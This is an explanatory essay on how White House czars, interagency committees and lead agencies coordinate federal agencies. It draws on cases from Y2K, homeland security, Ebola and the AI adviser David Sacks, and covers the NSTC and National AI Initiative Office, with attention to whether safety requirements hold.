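# White House czars, coordinating offices and lead agencies in disputes over who runs federal AI policy

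## Why agencies compete, and what a White House coordinator can do about it

A White House "czar" is the informal name for an official whom a president asks to coordinate several federal agencies on one issue, usually without command over any of them. Presidents tend to appoint czars for problems such as drug abuse, energy supply or terrorism, when several departments each hold part of the money and legal power to deal with them. Two other common choices are an interagency committee, where officials from the departments concerned try to settle a shared policy, and a lead agency, an existing department or agency that the president or Congress names as chiefly responsible for the shared task.

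Czars, coordinating offices and lead agencies are needed because of turf conflict, the rivalry between agencies over jurisdiction, money, staff or credit. This rivalry has a long history, and in 2026 it broke out over who should test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It matters most in dangerous work, where one agency may do the work while another holds the safety function, meaning the staff and authority to find danger and to delay or stop work because of it. If someone then objects to a safety requirement, the outcome depends on who can give orders to whom and who controls the money.

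### How money and orders move

In testimony to a Senate committee, *Presidential use of White House “Czars”*, Pfiffner (2009) listed the powers by which Congress controls administration: it creates agencies, authorises programmes, appropriates money and oversees how the executive branch carries out the laws. Each appropriation goes into a particular agency's account, for purposes set by statute. Neither the Army nor the White House can use money from the Energy Department's account to pay the Army's bills unless a law allows it.

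The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' spending requests before they reach Congress. It is part of the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the offices that work directly for the president. Agencies send OMB their requests in the autumn, about a year before the money would become available. OMB's staff cut, raise or reshape the requests to fit the president's priorities and send back their decisions. Agency heads can appeal, and a few appeals reach the president. The president then sends Congress one combined request early in the new year. Congress doesn't have to follow it, and only an act of Congress gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to commit federal money. So a coordinator who wants another agency to hire ten safety inspectors has to persuade either the agency head, who drafts the request, or OMB, which can change it, and then the appropriations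 committees.

Statutes also determine who can give orders. A law that creates a power to license, inspect or fine usually gives it to a particular officer, such as a cabinet secretary, and the Senate confirms the most senior of these officers. Pfiffner borrowed the military distinction between "line" and "staff" to explain the role of White House aides. Line officers can hire, fire and commit money, while staff can only advise them. White House aides are staff. The president appoints them without Senate confirmation, and the law authorises them only to advise. An aide may pass on the president's orders but cannot legally issue their own.

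In 1937 the Brownlow Committee, which Franklin Roosevelt had set up to study the management of the executive branch, proposed a handful of presidential aides with no power to decide or instruct in their own right. Roosevelt's own executive order denied them authority over anyone in any department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). The White House staff has since grown to hundreds of people, and Pfiffner concedes that they often make important decisions. He adds that the weight of those decisions depends entirely "on the willingness of the president to back them up".

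### Why agencies guard their ground

A cabinet secretary who refuses a coordinator may be protecting the agency's autonomy rather than acting out of pettiness or a desire for power. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought autonomy was agencies' dominant motive. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, reports that Wilson defined it as undisputed jurisdiction over a policy area, so a highly autonomous agency has few rivals and few political constraints from above. Anthony Downs and other scholars of bureaucracy had assumed instead that agencies want to expand, with more money, more staff and less accountability. Ellison supports Wilson's view by arguing that each new responsibility brings new overseers and interest groups, so growth takes away some of an agency's freedom.

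Agencies sometimes turn down money or duties. The policy consultant davekasten picks out several cases in a review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*. The armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less oversight by the Pentagon. The FBI did not want funding for narcotics investigations, because its agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. Wilson chose these cases himself, his method was descriptive, and he doubted that anyone would ever produce a real theory of organisations. Still, the cases suggest that a coordinator cannot count on winning an agency's consent by offering it more money.

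Ellison names three ways agencies protect their autonomy: they avoid control by elected officials, resist predation by other agencies and avoid functions they do not want. A safety requirement from outside can provoke all three, since the White House asks for it, a rival agency may run the check, and it brings paperwork that nobody in the agency requested. The agency may then appear to comply without changing its main work. After the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the Army Corps of Engineers wrote environmental goals, built new internal structures and let citizens take part in its decisions. But the researchers Mazmanian and Nienaber, whose work Ellison summarises, found that its core task of developing water projects did not change. At best, new projects were delayed or modified. Delay and modification are what a safety requirement usually asks for, however, so the finding also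 suggests that such a requirement can work without changing an agency's core task.

Giving the safety job to an agency that does not want it is also risky. According to Wilson, inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, focused on minor, clear-cut violations that were easy to write up and neglected more serious health hazards that were harder to measure. The Social Security Administration, which took pride in sending cheques on time, missed deadlines and lost morale when Congress gave it the adversarial job of deciding who counted as disabled.

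Agencies do sometimes cooperate. An article on *executive coalition building*, which uses data on dozens of agencies over seventeen years, found that they are most likely to form coalitions when they disagree with the president and agree with one another. The OMB unit that reviews regulations was also less likely to ask for changes to policies that such coalitions produced. A czar who speaks for the president may therefore face several agencies that are already united.

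Harold Seidman, an authority on public administration, doubted that any organisational device could remove these conflicts. He compared the search for one to the medieval quest for the philosopher's stone, and mocked the hope that a good coordination formula could "reconcile the irreconcilable". He called coordinating committees the "crabgrass in government". *The Search for the Philosopher’s Stone*, an essay on a Middlebury College site, develops his reasoning, arguing that coordination is never neutral because it must take some autonomy from agencies to work. Agencies will go along if they share an interest, agree on the mission, or let the coordinator impose a view, but coordinators almost never control an agency's resources or define its mission.

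The essay's main case is the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004 to bring sixteen intelligence agencies together after the attacks of September 11. Dennis Blair, who held the post, tried to take control over where the CIA placed its officers abroad. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, resisted, and the Obama administration sided with Panetta even though Blair's post was established by statute. The essay also describes a subtler problem, that a coordinator can give the agency with the actual power someone else to blame. After a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner in December 2009, a State Department official explained that the department had not revoked his visa because it was up to the new counterterrorism centre to ask. The essay relies on press reports from soon after the event, so its account of the visa is provisional.

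Its remedy is to give operating agencies autonomy and resources and hold them accountable when they fail. That has some appeal for intelligence gathering, but it suits a safety requirement badly, because the agency that would gain autonomy is often the one objecting to the requirement, and it would be held accountable only after an accident.

### What counts as a czar

According to Nextgov's *That Time the Federal Government Was Ruled By Czars* (2023), the American use of "czar" spread during the First World War, when Woodrow Wilson put Bernard Baruch in charge of the War Industries Board and people began to call him the "czar of American industry". In September 1942 a newspaper cartoonist drew Roosevelt's czars of prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar would sit.

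Sources disagree on how many czars there have been. Johnston's newspaper column *Q&A on the News* (2014) gives three counts for Barack Obama alone: 32 from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 29 from Politico, and 3 from Justin Vaughn, a political scientist who had co-written a book on the subject. Ballotpedia's *Czar (administrative state)* lists 38 czar titles held by 50 people under Obama, 39 of them not confirmed by the Senate, and 33 titles held by 49 people under George W. Bush, 28 of them unconfirmed.

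The figures differ partly because some people count titles and others count officeholders. More importantly, the press has applied the label to jobs with little in common legally. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 study found it attached to White House assistants whom the president appoints alone, to a deputy secretary of the interior (the "water czar"), and to the head of OMB's regulatory review office, whose post has a statutory basis and requires Senate confirmation. Pfiffner counts only White House staff whom the president has designated to coordinate a policy across agencies and whom the Senate has not confirmed. Some critics, as The Washington Times (2011) reported, use a wider definition that includes confirmed officials. Pfiffner's definition would exclude the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, the original "drug czar", because the Senate confirms the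 director, yet his own testimony uses the drug czar as an example of the role's frustrations. The legal powers of a post matter more than its nickname in judging who can enforce a requirement, and for that purpose it is more useful to define a czar broadly, as anyone charged with coordinating several agencies on one issue, usually without command over them.

Scholars also disagree about whether czars do any good. *Czars in the White House* (Vaughn and Villalobos 2015) describes appointing them as a presidential strategy for getting around partisan polarisation and the complexity of the federal government. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it "a legitimate presidential gambit" that sometimes achieves real success. Another holds that czars generally fail, make it unclear who has authority and lower the morale of the officials who remain responsible. In *The Policy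 Czar Debate* (2012), Vaughn and Villalobos concluded that results under Obama were mixed and that the political and organisational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits. Vaughn told Johnston that of the three people he counted as real Obama czars, only Nancy-Ann DeParle, who handled health care, had the authority that the word suggests.

### Five sources of a coordinator's power

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Coordinative Mechanisms* (2002) found hundreds of coordinating arrangements in the federal government, no two of them identical. Despite this variety, a coordinator has only a few tools to draw on.

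Access to the president is the most personal source of a coordinator's influence. If everyone believes an aide has the president's ear, the aide can get calls returned and disputes settled without any legal power. The Congressional Research Service judged that closeness to George W. Bush was perhaps the most important strength of the first director of the Office of Homeland Security, which Bush created after the September 11 attacks. But presidents have little time, and Pfiffner warns that czars can appeal to the president "only so many times". Influence through access is also harder for Congress to examine, because presidents often resist letting their staff testify. Congress can summon the cabinet secretary who carried out a decision, but it may never learn why a White House aide gave way on a point of safety.

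Convening is the power to call agencies to a meeting, set the agenda and write the first draft. Much of a committee's work depends on this power, often combined with authority to review agencies' actions and report on them to the president, Congress or the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* distinguishes coordination from collaboration, which takes place among relative equals. The distinction matters when those equals disagree, because none of them can compel another.

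Budget review lets a coordinator examine other agencies' spending plans before they become part of the president's request, but the strength of this power varies widely. The homeland security director could advise agencies on their budgets and certify to OMB whether the funding was adequate. Without a new law, he could not veto a budget, grant money of his own or move funds between agencies. Congress gave the drug czar a stronger, statutory power to certify budgets.

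Statute is the fourth source. A president can create an office by executive order in a day, and a successor can abolish it as quickly. The Congressional Research Service lists this flexibility among the advantages of coordinating bodies over full reorganisations, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs a rule to last. An executive order also cannot reach as far as a statute. The homeland security office, created by executive order, had no jurisdiction over the Postal Service or the independent regulatory commissions. Congress can also refuse to fund a post it did not create. Appropriations acts in 2011 and 2014 barred funding for several White House positions, including the directors for health reform and urban affairs and the assistant for energy and climate change. OMB objected that the president has the right to seek advice from whomever he chooses. A statute protects a post and can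 grant it powers, but as Blair discovered, those powers may not include the one needed in a particular dispute.

The last source, directive authority, is the legal power to order another agency to act. It is rare. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service named the Director of Central Intelligence and the Director of the Secret Service among the few officers who had it. Of the two, only the Director of Central Intelligence could also review, approve and change other agencies' budgets. A presidential memorandum that puts one department in charge may not confer this power. In April 1966 Lyndon Johnson gave the Secretary of State supervision and control of all overseas interdepartmental programmes, but an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review judged that his directive had "legal disabilities". In 1970 Robert Wood, a former cabinet secretary, proposed giving a single lead agency final authority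 over programmes that several agencies shared. Levine (1970), in *How Government Works*, counted this among suggestions that at best went against the nature of federal bureaucracies, which exist partly to represent particular interests.

The usual position of each arrangement looks like this, though a specific law or order can change any entry.

| Source of power | White House coordinator | Interagency committee | Lead agency |
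|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Strong while the president stays interested | Through the chair, if at all | Through the agency's head, who competes with other cabinet members |
| Convening | Yes | Its main power | Yes, among agencies that see themselves as equals |
| Budget review | Sometimes, usually advisory | Rarely | Its own budget; seldom anyone else's |
| Statute | Some posts have one | Some committees have one | Yes, for its own programmes |
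| Directive authority | Almost never | No | Over its own staff; over other agencies only where a law grants it |

### Three tests for a safety requirement

Most writing on czars and committees is about whether coordination improved, meaning whether agencies shared information, met on time and agreed on a plan. Whether a safety requirement held is a separate question, and a group can do well on one and badly on the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)* describes agencies that join an interagency group and then try to minimise the number of new requirements, or dilute them, so that they can carry on operating as before. Such a group may finish early with every agency's signature because the requirement has become too weak for anyone to object to. Another group may quarrel bitterly for months and still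 do better on safety, because the dangerous work waits in the meantime, as the rule requires.

That standard has three tests, which a hypothetical rule can illustrate. Suppose inspectors from a health agency must check the packaging before any federal laboratory ships live samples of a dangerous virus.

The first test is whether the requirement holds when a rival agency objects. Suppose an Army laboratory has a field trial on Monday, the inspectors cannot come until Thursday, and the Army argues that national defence cannot wait. The requirement passes if the Army holds the crate until the inspection, or if someone with legal authority to change the requirement does so openly. It fails if the Army ships the crate anyway and the health agency finds out the following week.

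The second question is whether the rule holds when the president's attention moves on. A year later there is a banking crisis, and the president has not mentioned the rule for months. The coordinator cannot get a meeting. The health agency, short of money, proposes to halve its team of inspectors and let laboratories check their own packaging on busy days. If the inspections continue anyway, something other than the president's interest is sustaining them.

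The third is whether the rule survives a change in the people in charge. An election might bring in a health secretary who used to run one of the laboratories and a coordinator who has never heard of the rule. If either of them can waive the check with a one-line memo, the rule will last only as long as the officials in charge support it. Requiring an act of Congress to drop it would force opponents to make their case in public first.

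## Czars who rely on access to the president

A czar without statutory authority, a budget or the power to give orders has to rely on the president's authority. When two agencies disagree, the czar calls both to the White House, proposes a settlement and implies that the president would choose the same one. If both agencies believe this, the dispute doesn't have to go to the president.

At a hearing in October 2009, Senator Robert Bennett described what it is like for agencies to deal with White House staff who have access to the president (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent*, 2011). When he worked in the Nixon administration, he and his colleagues went to the White House to argue for a proposal before Caspar Weinberger, then head of OMB. Weinberger left to see the president, ran into the presidential assistant John Ehrlichman,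 and came back grinning. He reported that Ehrlichman had said no and saw no point in continuing the meeting.

Lee Casey, a lawyer who had served in the Justice Department under Reagan and the first President Bush, answered that the cabinet officers had every right to insist on hearing the order from the president, since an aide cannot legally give it. He also thought making an agency act against its wishes was "a heavy lift", because agencies handle hundreds of important issues and only a few can reach the president. An aide's "no" therefore works only while agencies believe the president would confirm it, and a secretary who suspects the president has lost interest can wait.

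Kristine Gebbie, whom Bill Clinton made the first "AIDS czar" in 1993, recalled in Government Executive's *Three Former Policy Czars Offer Advice for Ebola Point Man Ron Klain* that she got very little direction beyond a request for a weekly report. The White House was busy with its health plan and a dispute over gay people in the military, and it left her alone because appointing her had already kept a campaign promise. Staff cuts forced her to borrow people from other agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had wanted the post for itself and answered her requests grudgingly. Before leaving after a year, she did persuade every cabinet agency to begin educating its employees about AIDS, which probably required little of them.

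### John Koskinen and the Year 2000 problem

Many older computer systems would have read the year 2000 as 1900, which could corrupt data or crash the system. Federal agencies were slow to start repairs. In November 1997 Bennett, who led the Senate's work on the problem, asked Clinton for a "Y2K czar". Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB, to chair it. The next month the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) that agencies would not fix all their critical systems in time at their current pace.

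Koskinen's mandate was to oversee the agencies' work, speak for the government, and coordinate with states, local authorities and private industry. His staff was small, and the agencies owned the computers and employed the people who could repair them. But he had a goal anyone could check. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), Clinton wanted no disruption to any system critical to the government's mission and told agency heads to give the work their highest priority.

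OMB supplied most of the pressure on agencies to make Y2K repairs. It collected regular progress reports from them and published the share of critical systems that were ready, so a department could not hide a slow start. According to GAO, OMB had primary oversight of the repairs and assigned a lead agency to every programme with a large effect on the public. Each lead agency had to bring its partners together, plan with them how to keep the programme running, and announce by the autumn of 1999 that it worked from end to end. A House subcommittee graded the departments on report cards, which the Energy Department said got its senior managers' attention. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years.

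Agencies also received extra money for Y2K repairs. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testimony on the costs, cites an initial federal estimate of $2.3 billion. The final cost was more than $8 billion. In the autumn of 1998 Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which OMB released to agencies as they showed a need for it. Agencies still had to delay some other computer projects, but they did not have to pay for all the Y2K work out of their ordinary programmes.

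In May 1997 OMB reported that 21 per cent of the critical systems at the 24 largest departments and agencies were ready. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9 per cent. The council's Information Coordination Center, which Koskinen had put under Peter Kind in spring 1999, worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January and received few reports of serious failures. A ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. A system that warns airports of dangerous wind shifts stopped for about two hours at eight sites. Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. The council stayed open to monitor the leap day on 29 February 2000 and closed that spring (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000).

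It is harder to settle how much credit Koskinen deserves. He argued in International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet New Year showed the repairs had succeeded. The failures that did occur suggest the danger was real. Yet developing countries also escaped serious disruption, although many of them depended less on computers. The 21 per cent figure dates from nine months before his council existed, so some of the improvement came before him. Senator Christopher Dodd, Bennett's deputy on the Senate committee, had predicted that people would accuse the committee of raising a false alarm if nothing went wrong and of failing to act if something did.

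Y2K was also an unusually easy test of a coordinator, because every agency needed the repairs to keep its own work running. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that managers acted once they understood that their programmes would stop otherwise. Agencies were late, overstretched or inattentive, but none had a mission that conflicted with the repairs. Koskinen's record therefore offers little evidence on whether a czar can keep a safety requirement in place when an agency wants it removed. He also did not have to cope with a loss of interest, since the fixed deadline kept attention on the problem, or with a change of president, since Clinton was in office throughout.

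### Tom Ridge and the Office of Homeland Security

George W. Bush offered Tom Ridge, then governor of Pennsylvania, a White House job after the September 11 attacks. Ridge accepted before anyone had written a job description. On 8 October 2001, the day Ridge was sworn in, Bush signed the executive order that created the Office of Homeland Security and set out its duties, chiefly to coordinate the national effort against terrorist attacks.

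Ridge had better access than most czars. His desk was across the hall from the Oval Office, and Bush had both the OMB director, Mitch Daniels, and the White House chief of staff, Andy Card, work closely with him. The access helped at once. Letters containing anthrax had begun to kill people, and for several days the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies spoke to the public separately. Ridge gathered the officials in the Roosevelt Room and told them that the message would come through him. By his own account, this worked very well.

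Ridge's plans for the border went worse, because they would have taken staff and money away from cabinet members. Customs inspectors belonged to the Treasury, the Border Patrol to the Justice Department, and other border staff to other departments. Late in 2001 Ridge proposed combining several of these agencies, but the secretaries who stood to lose them objected, and the plan stalled. Ridge could only advise on their budgets, so he had no money to bargain with. For 2003, Bush asked Congress to roughly double homeland security spending to about $38 billion, with nearly all of it going to the departments that Ridge was trying to coordinate.

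A few White House aides then secretly drafted a plan for a new department, and the secrecy gave the cabinet little chance to resist. Bush announced the plan in June 2002, and Congress passed the law that November. The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003 with Ridge as its first secretary. It absorbed 22 agencies, including those that had guarded the border for other departments. The president's backing had produced a far bigger reorganisation than the one Ridge had failed to negotiate, but moving the agencies and their money required a law.

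The White House kept a homeland security adviser after the department opened. Ridge told the senators that his successors in that role, John Gordon and Fran Townsend, had helped him by developing policy without trying to set it. But while he was secretary, White House staff also turned down his proposals for organising the department, which he believed he understood better than they did.

### Ron Klain and Ebola

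In October 2014 Barack Obama named Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the government's response to Ebola. A traveller from Liberia had died of the disease in Dallas, and two of his nurses had caught it. Thad Allen, a retired Coast Guard admiral who had led the federal responses to Hurricane Katrina and the 2010 Gulf oil spill, said Klain would have to coordinate the work of the CDC and NIH, transport hubs, border control, and state and local hospitals.

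Ridge told Government Executive that he sympathized with Klain but worried that Klain worked "two steps removed" from the president. Critics had complained that Klain had no medical training, but Ridge did not think that mattered. He would have preferred Obama to choose Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, who already ran a department. Ridge said that "it's tough to coordinate without a checkbook" in Washington, and that getting things done depended on the president's involvement as well as control over the flow of funds.

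Klain never had his own budget, and he worked with a small White House team. But in November 2014 Obama asked Congress for about $6.2 billion in emergency funds, and in December Congress approved about $5.4 billion, which went to HHS, the State Department and other agencies. Klain left in February 2015, after roughly four months. By then the epidemic in West Africa was shrinking, although it didn't end until 2016. Nobody caught Ebola inside the United States after the two Dallas nurses.

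This case is weak evidence for Klain's personal effect, though it is usually told as a success. Both nurses had caught the virus before he took the job, and hospitals and the CDC were already changing their procedures. The case does suggest that Ridge's condition was a little too strict. A coordinator can do the job without controlling the money if the president requests funds and Congress grants them quickly, which tends to happen when voters are frightened.

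### David Sacks and artificial intelligence

In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, announced that the Silicon Valley investor David Sacks would be his AI and crypto czar. Sacks's formal position was a modest one, as a special adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and a "special government employee", a category for people who do temporary work for the government. According to a September letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365, and a day counts if they are paid for it or do more than trivial work. They have looser ethics rules, and private firms may pay them for the time they spend on government work.

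Sacks kept his place at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. Sacks had no agency or programme budget. His closest colleague on AI was Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser.

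An executive order in January 2025 gave Sacks, along with the president's science adviser and the national security adviser, 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House published that July. Krishnan also shaped the plan, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026). Sacks presided over a loosening of Biden-era limits on AI chip shipments to China, as Reuters reported in *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role*. He left a week after the administration released a framework for AI policy.

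These are real results for a part-time adviser, but they fitted Trump's own wish to remove restrictions on the industry. The Commerce Department controlled the chip rules, so Sacks also needed its officers to act. His record shows what a czar can do when the president already agrees with the goal. A safety requirement would require the same departments to take on new checks and companies to accept delays, and Sacks's tenure provides no example of a czar winning that kind of argument.

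David Sacks announced his departure on 26 March 2026, saying that his time as a special government employee had run out. The limit is 130 days worked, and Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he had not worked them consecutively, which allowed him to stay for well over a year. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but runs no programmes. Krishnan left at the end of June, and Trump did not name another AI czar until October.

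Sacks remained influential after leaving his post. He was involved in the dispute over a May 2026 order on frontier AI, which Trump cancelled. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him calling fears about the technology a "panic". That month he also supported the idea of a slowdown, but according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, he told the companies' leaders to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. In October Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* listed him among the outside participants in a new White House task force that will report on AI's risks.

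When a czar's power comes from access to the president, it belongs to the person rather than the office, and the czar can keep it after leaving. A former czar with no remaining responsibility for a safety requirement might then have more influence over it than anyone else, including the official in charge of it.

### The argument over accountability

Members of Congress also object that they cannot easily question czars. The dispute intensified in 2009. The Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge* cites a Washington Post survey that found 18 new czars under Obama who were not subject to Senate confirmation, in addition to four carried over from Bush. Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat, wrote to Obama that February to warn that the rapid growth of White House staff's power could threaten constitutional checks and balances.

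Susan Collins, the senior Republican on the homeland security committee, gave the example of Carol Browner, Obama's energy and climate adviser. Browner had negotiated with the car industry over emission standards, even though the Supreme Court had held in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for them. Casey rightly replied that Congress could summon the EPA administrator and the cabinet secretaries who had made the deal binding, since whoever signs a rule must defend it. Collins was also right when she answered that these officials had not done the negotiating and couldn't explain it.

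Presidents had also bypassed a post that Congress deliberately made accountable. In 2007 Congress created a coordinator for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and required Senate confirmation. Neither Bush nor Obama filled the post. Each appointed his own White House adviser on the subject, who Collins said had the same duties. Casey thought Congress had gone too far by trying to choose the president's chief adviser. Senator Claire McCaskill pointed out that an expert commission had recommended abolishing the post, but agreed with Collins that presidents should fill it until Congress abolished it.

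The White House refused to send witnesses to a separate Senate hearing on czars that October. Its counsel, Gregory Craig, wrote that the advisers raised no legitimate concerns about accountability. He argued that the Constitution did not require the Senate to confirm them because they gave advice and coordinated departments but held none of the government's sovereign powers. Pfiffner, who testified to Collins's committee, accepted part of this argument. He thought presidents were entitled to confidential staff, as senators and Supreme Court justices are, but he found it troubling that an order required Nancy-Ann DeParle, Obama's health adviser, to "implement" initiatives as well as develop them.

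Presidents decide whether their czars testify to Congress, and some have allowed it. Harold Relyea, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, found that Donald Nelson, who ran war production for Franklin Roosevelt, appeared three times before a single Senate committee between 1941 and 1943. Koskinen testified to Congress and met Bennett every Wednesday afternoon. Ridge, on Bush's instructions, did not testify until the White House and Congress began discussing the new department. He offered private briefings instead, which Byrd repeatedly told him were no substitute for public hearings.

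In September 2009 Collins proposed denying funds to any White House coordinator without a statutory post unless the president certified that the coordinator would answer reasonable requests for testimony or information. The amendment failed on a procedural point. From 2011, Congress instead cut off money for particular posts, such as those for health reform and climate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2014 funding law also covered a Treasury adviser on the car industry.

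The ban probably changed little. Browner had left the White House by the spring of 2011, and DeParle had moved to another job there. The ban did not prevent Obama from appointing Klain, because Ebola was not on the list. Unlike Collins's amendment, it also did nothing to make the remaining czars testify. Congress can get answers more reliably by putting a coordinator's post into law. Senator Joseph Lieberman noted that it had done this with the drug czar, who does testify. Ridge was wary of doing the same for other coordinators, because a stronger coordinator might undermine the secretary whom Congress already holds responsible.

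### What the successes share

Koskinen has the clearest record of the four men, and he also had the most advantages: a fixed deadline, a percentage that OMB published, OMB staff pressing the agencies, and emergency money. Klain had emergency money and a result that the public could count in new cases, but no fixed date. Ridge had OMB's support and growing budgets, but no agreed measure of whether the country was safer, and his clearest early success was in public communication. Sacks met a deadline for a document, and his other results depended on agencies doing what the president already wanted.

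Four cases cannot show which of these advantages matters most, particularly since scholars and journalists remember czars who worked in a crisis and forget many others. But two of the cases count against Vaughn's finding that czars tend to be stronger when the president wants them than when Congress demands them. Koskinen, the stronger czar, got his job after a senator asked for it, while Gebbie's post came from the president's own campaign promise.

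A permanent safety requirement lacks most of what helped Koskinen. It has no final date, and when it works, nothing happens, which makes its budget easy to cut. It also asks some agencies to accept delays that don't benefit them. The government could copy two parts of the Y2K effort for such a requirement, the regular public reports and the control over when agencies received extra money. Both belonged to OMB, and Koskinen could use them only because OMB supported him.

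## Interagency committees and small support offices: the NSTC and the National AI Initiative Office

After David Sacks left in March 2026, the White House had no AI czar for about six months. An interagency committee is less exposed to such gaps because its members are departments, which remain when officials leave. The main one for science policy is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body run by the White House. Its committees have coordinated federal work on AI since 2016. In January 2021 Congress gave them, by law, a small support office in the White House, the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO).

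### How the NSTC works

Bill Clinton created the NSTC in November 1993 with Executive Order 12881, which made the president its chair. Its members include the vice president, six cabinet secretaries and the heads of OMB, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the EPA. The full council seldom meets. The president's science adviser, who usually also directs OSTP, runs its business through committees.

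Clinton's order requires every department to coordinate its science policy through the council and to share its research budget requests with it, so that the council can advise OMB on them. Agencies must also provide the council with staff, office support and printing, but only as far as practicable, so an agency that says it has nobody to spare has not clearly broken the order.

The council has standing committees, and under them are subcommittees and working groups that do most of the drafting. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI rules and the bodies that oversee them, describes how the AI groups developed. In May 2016 the council's technology committee set up a subcommittee on machine learning. Two years later the White House created a more senior Select Committee on AI, and the subcommittee became its operating arm. A working group on AI research, covering 32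 agencies, followed in July 2018. By 2025 GAO counted ten executive branch groups that helped oversee or advise on federal AI.

NSTC committees work by consensus. Clinton's order contains no voting rule and gives no member the power to bind another. A working group writes a draft, its members take it back to their departments for clearance, and OSTP publishes it once nobody objects. A department that dislikes a passage can ask for softer wording or delay its answer. The chair can take the dispute to the science adviser and, in theory, to the president, but few disputes over a committee report would justify the president's time.

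Agencies also supply the people and money. Most members do committee work on top of their ordinary jobs. Others are "detailees", employees on loan to the White House, whose home agency often keeps paying them and can call them back. Congress's yearly spending laws generally forbid agencies to pool funds for an interagency body without specific approval, but they make an exception for NSTC projects, workshops and studies. Each agency decides how much to contribute.

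### What a committee can produce

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) followed an NSTC subcommittee on mineral supplies for almost nine years, so its work is unusually well documented. OSTP and the Energy and Interior Departments jointly led the subcommittee. Its job was to help agencies identify raw materials the country might run short of and respond to those risks.

GAO's *Advanced Technologies* (2016) found that the subcommittee's members had not agreed on who would do what and had no joint strategy or way to check results. Some member agencies had taken little or no part. OSTP then brought in more of them. Thirteen agencies and agency units attended a meeting in September 2017, including the Department of Homeland Security and the Forest Service, both of which GAO had noted were absent from earlier work.

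In June 2019 the Commerce Department, working with the subcommittee, published a national strategy with 24 goals and 61 recommendations, and named the agencies responsible for each recommendation. GAO accepted that this met its main requests, but when it reviewed the strategy again, it found that some features of an effective national strategy were missing. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that these included an account of what the strategy would cost.

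A committee can also agree on a common method. The minerals subcommittee had a screening test that gave early warning of minerals whose supply was at risk. GAO wanted it extended to other materials, and OSTP considered carbon fibre and critical chemicals, but the extra data would have required more staff. OSTP told GAO in 2017 that without new appropriations this work would be "necessarily circumscribed", and in 2020 that the US Geological Survey had the expertise but not the budget. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) still listed access to critical materials among OSTP's unfinished business. Nobody had opposed the idea, but it stalled because the subcommittee had no money of its own and could not make a member pay.

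Interagency bodies also commonly produce spending tallies. One example is the *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* from NITRD, a long-running programme that coordinates federal computing research. The supplement covers agencies from the National Security Agency to the National Archives. Such tallies let Congress see what the whole government plans to spend on a subject, which no single agency's budget shows.

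A committee that finds a gap in federal spending has few ways to fill it. If the Select Committee on AI concluded that the government was spending too little on AI safety research, it could recommend more to OMB, but OMB and Congress would decide. Any new money would go to an agency such as the NSF, whose director would choose the projects. If the NSF preferred to spend its existing money on something else, the committee could only note the gap in its next report.

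### What the National AI Initiative Act set up

Congress put AI coordination into law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, overriding a veto by Donald Trump, who had objected to other parts of the bill. The Act (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2020, in the U.S. Code) required the president to run a National AI Initiative covering research, training and the use of trustworthy AI, and created three bodies to help.

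The NAIIO is part of OSTP, and the OSTP director appoints its head. Its four duties are to give the two committees technical and administrative support, act as a contact point on federal AI activities, hold regular public outreach, and help agencies get access to the technology and know-how the initiative produces. The Act requires the office to have "sufficient staff", including detailees, but sets no number. It provides no money, but requires the OSTP director to send Congress a yearly estimate of the office's costs, with an agreed summary of what each agency will contribute.

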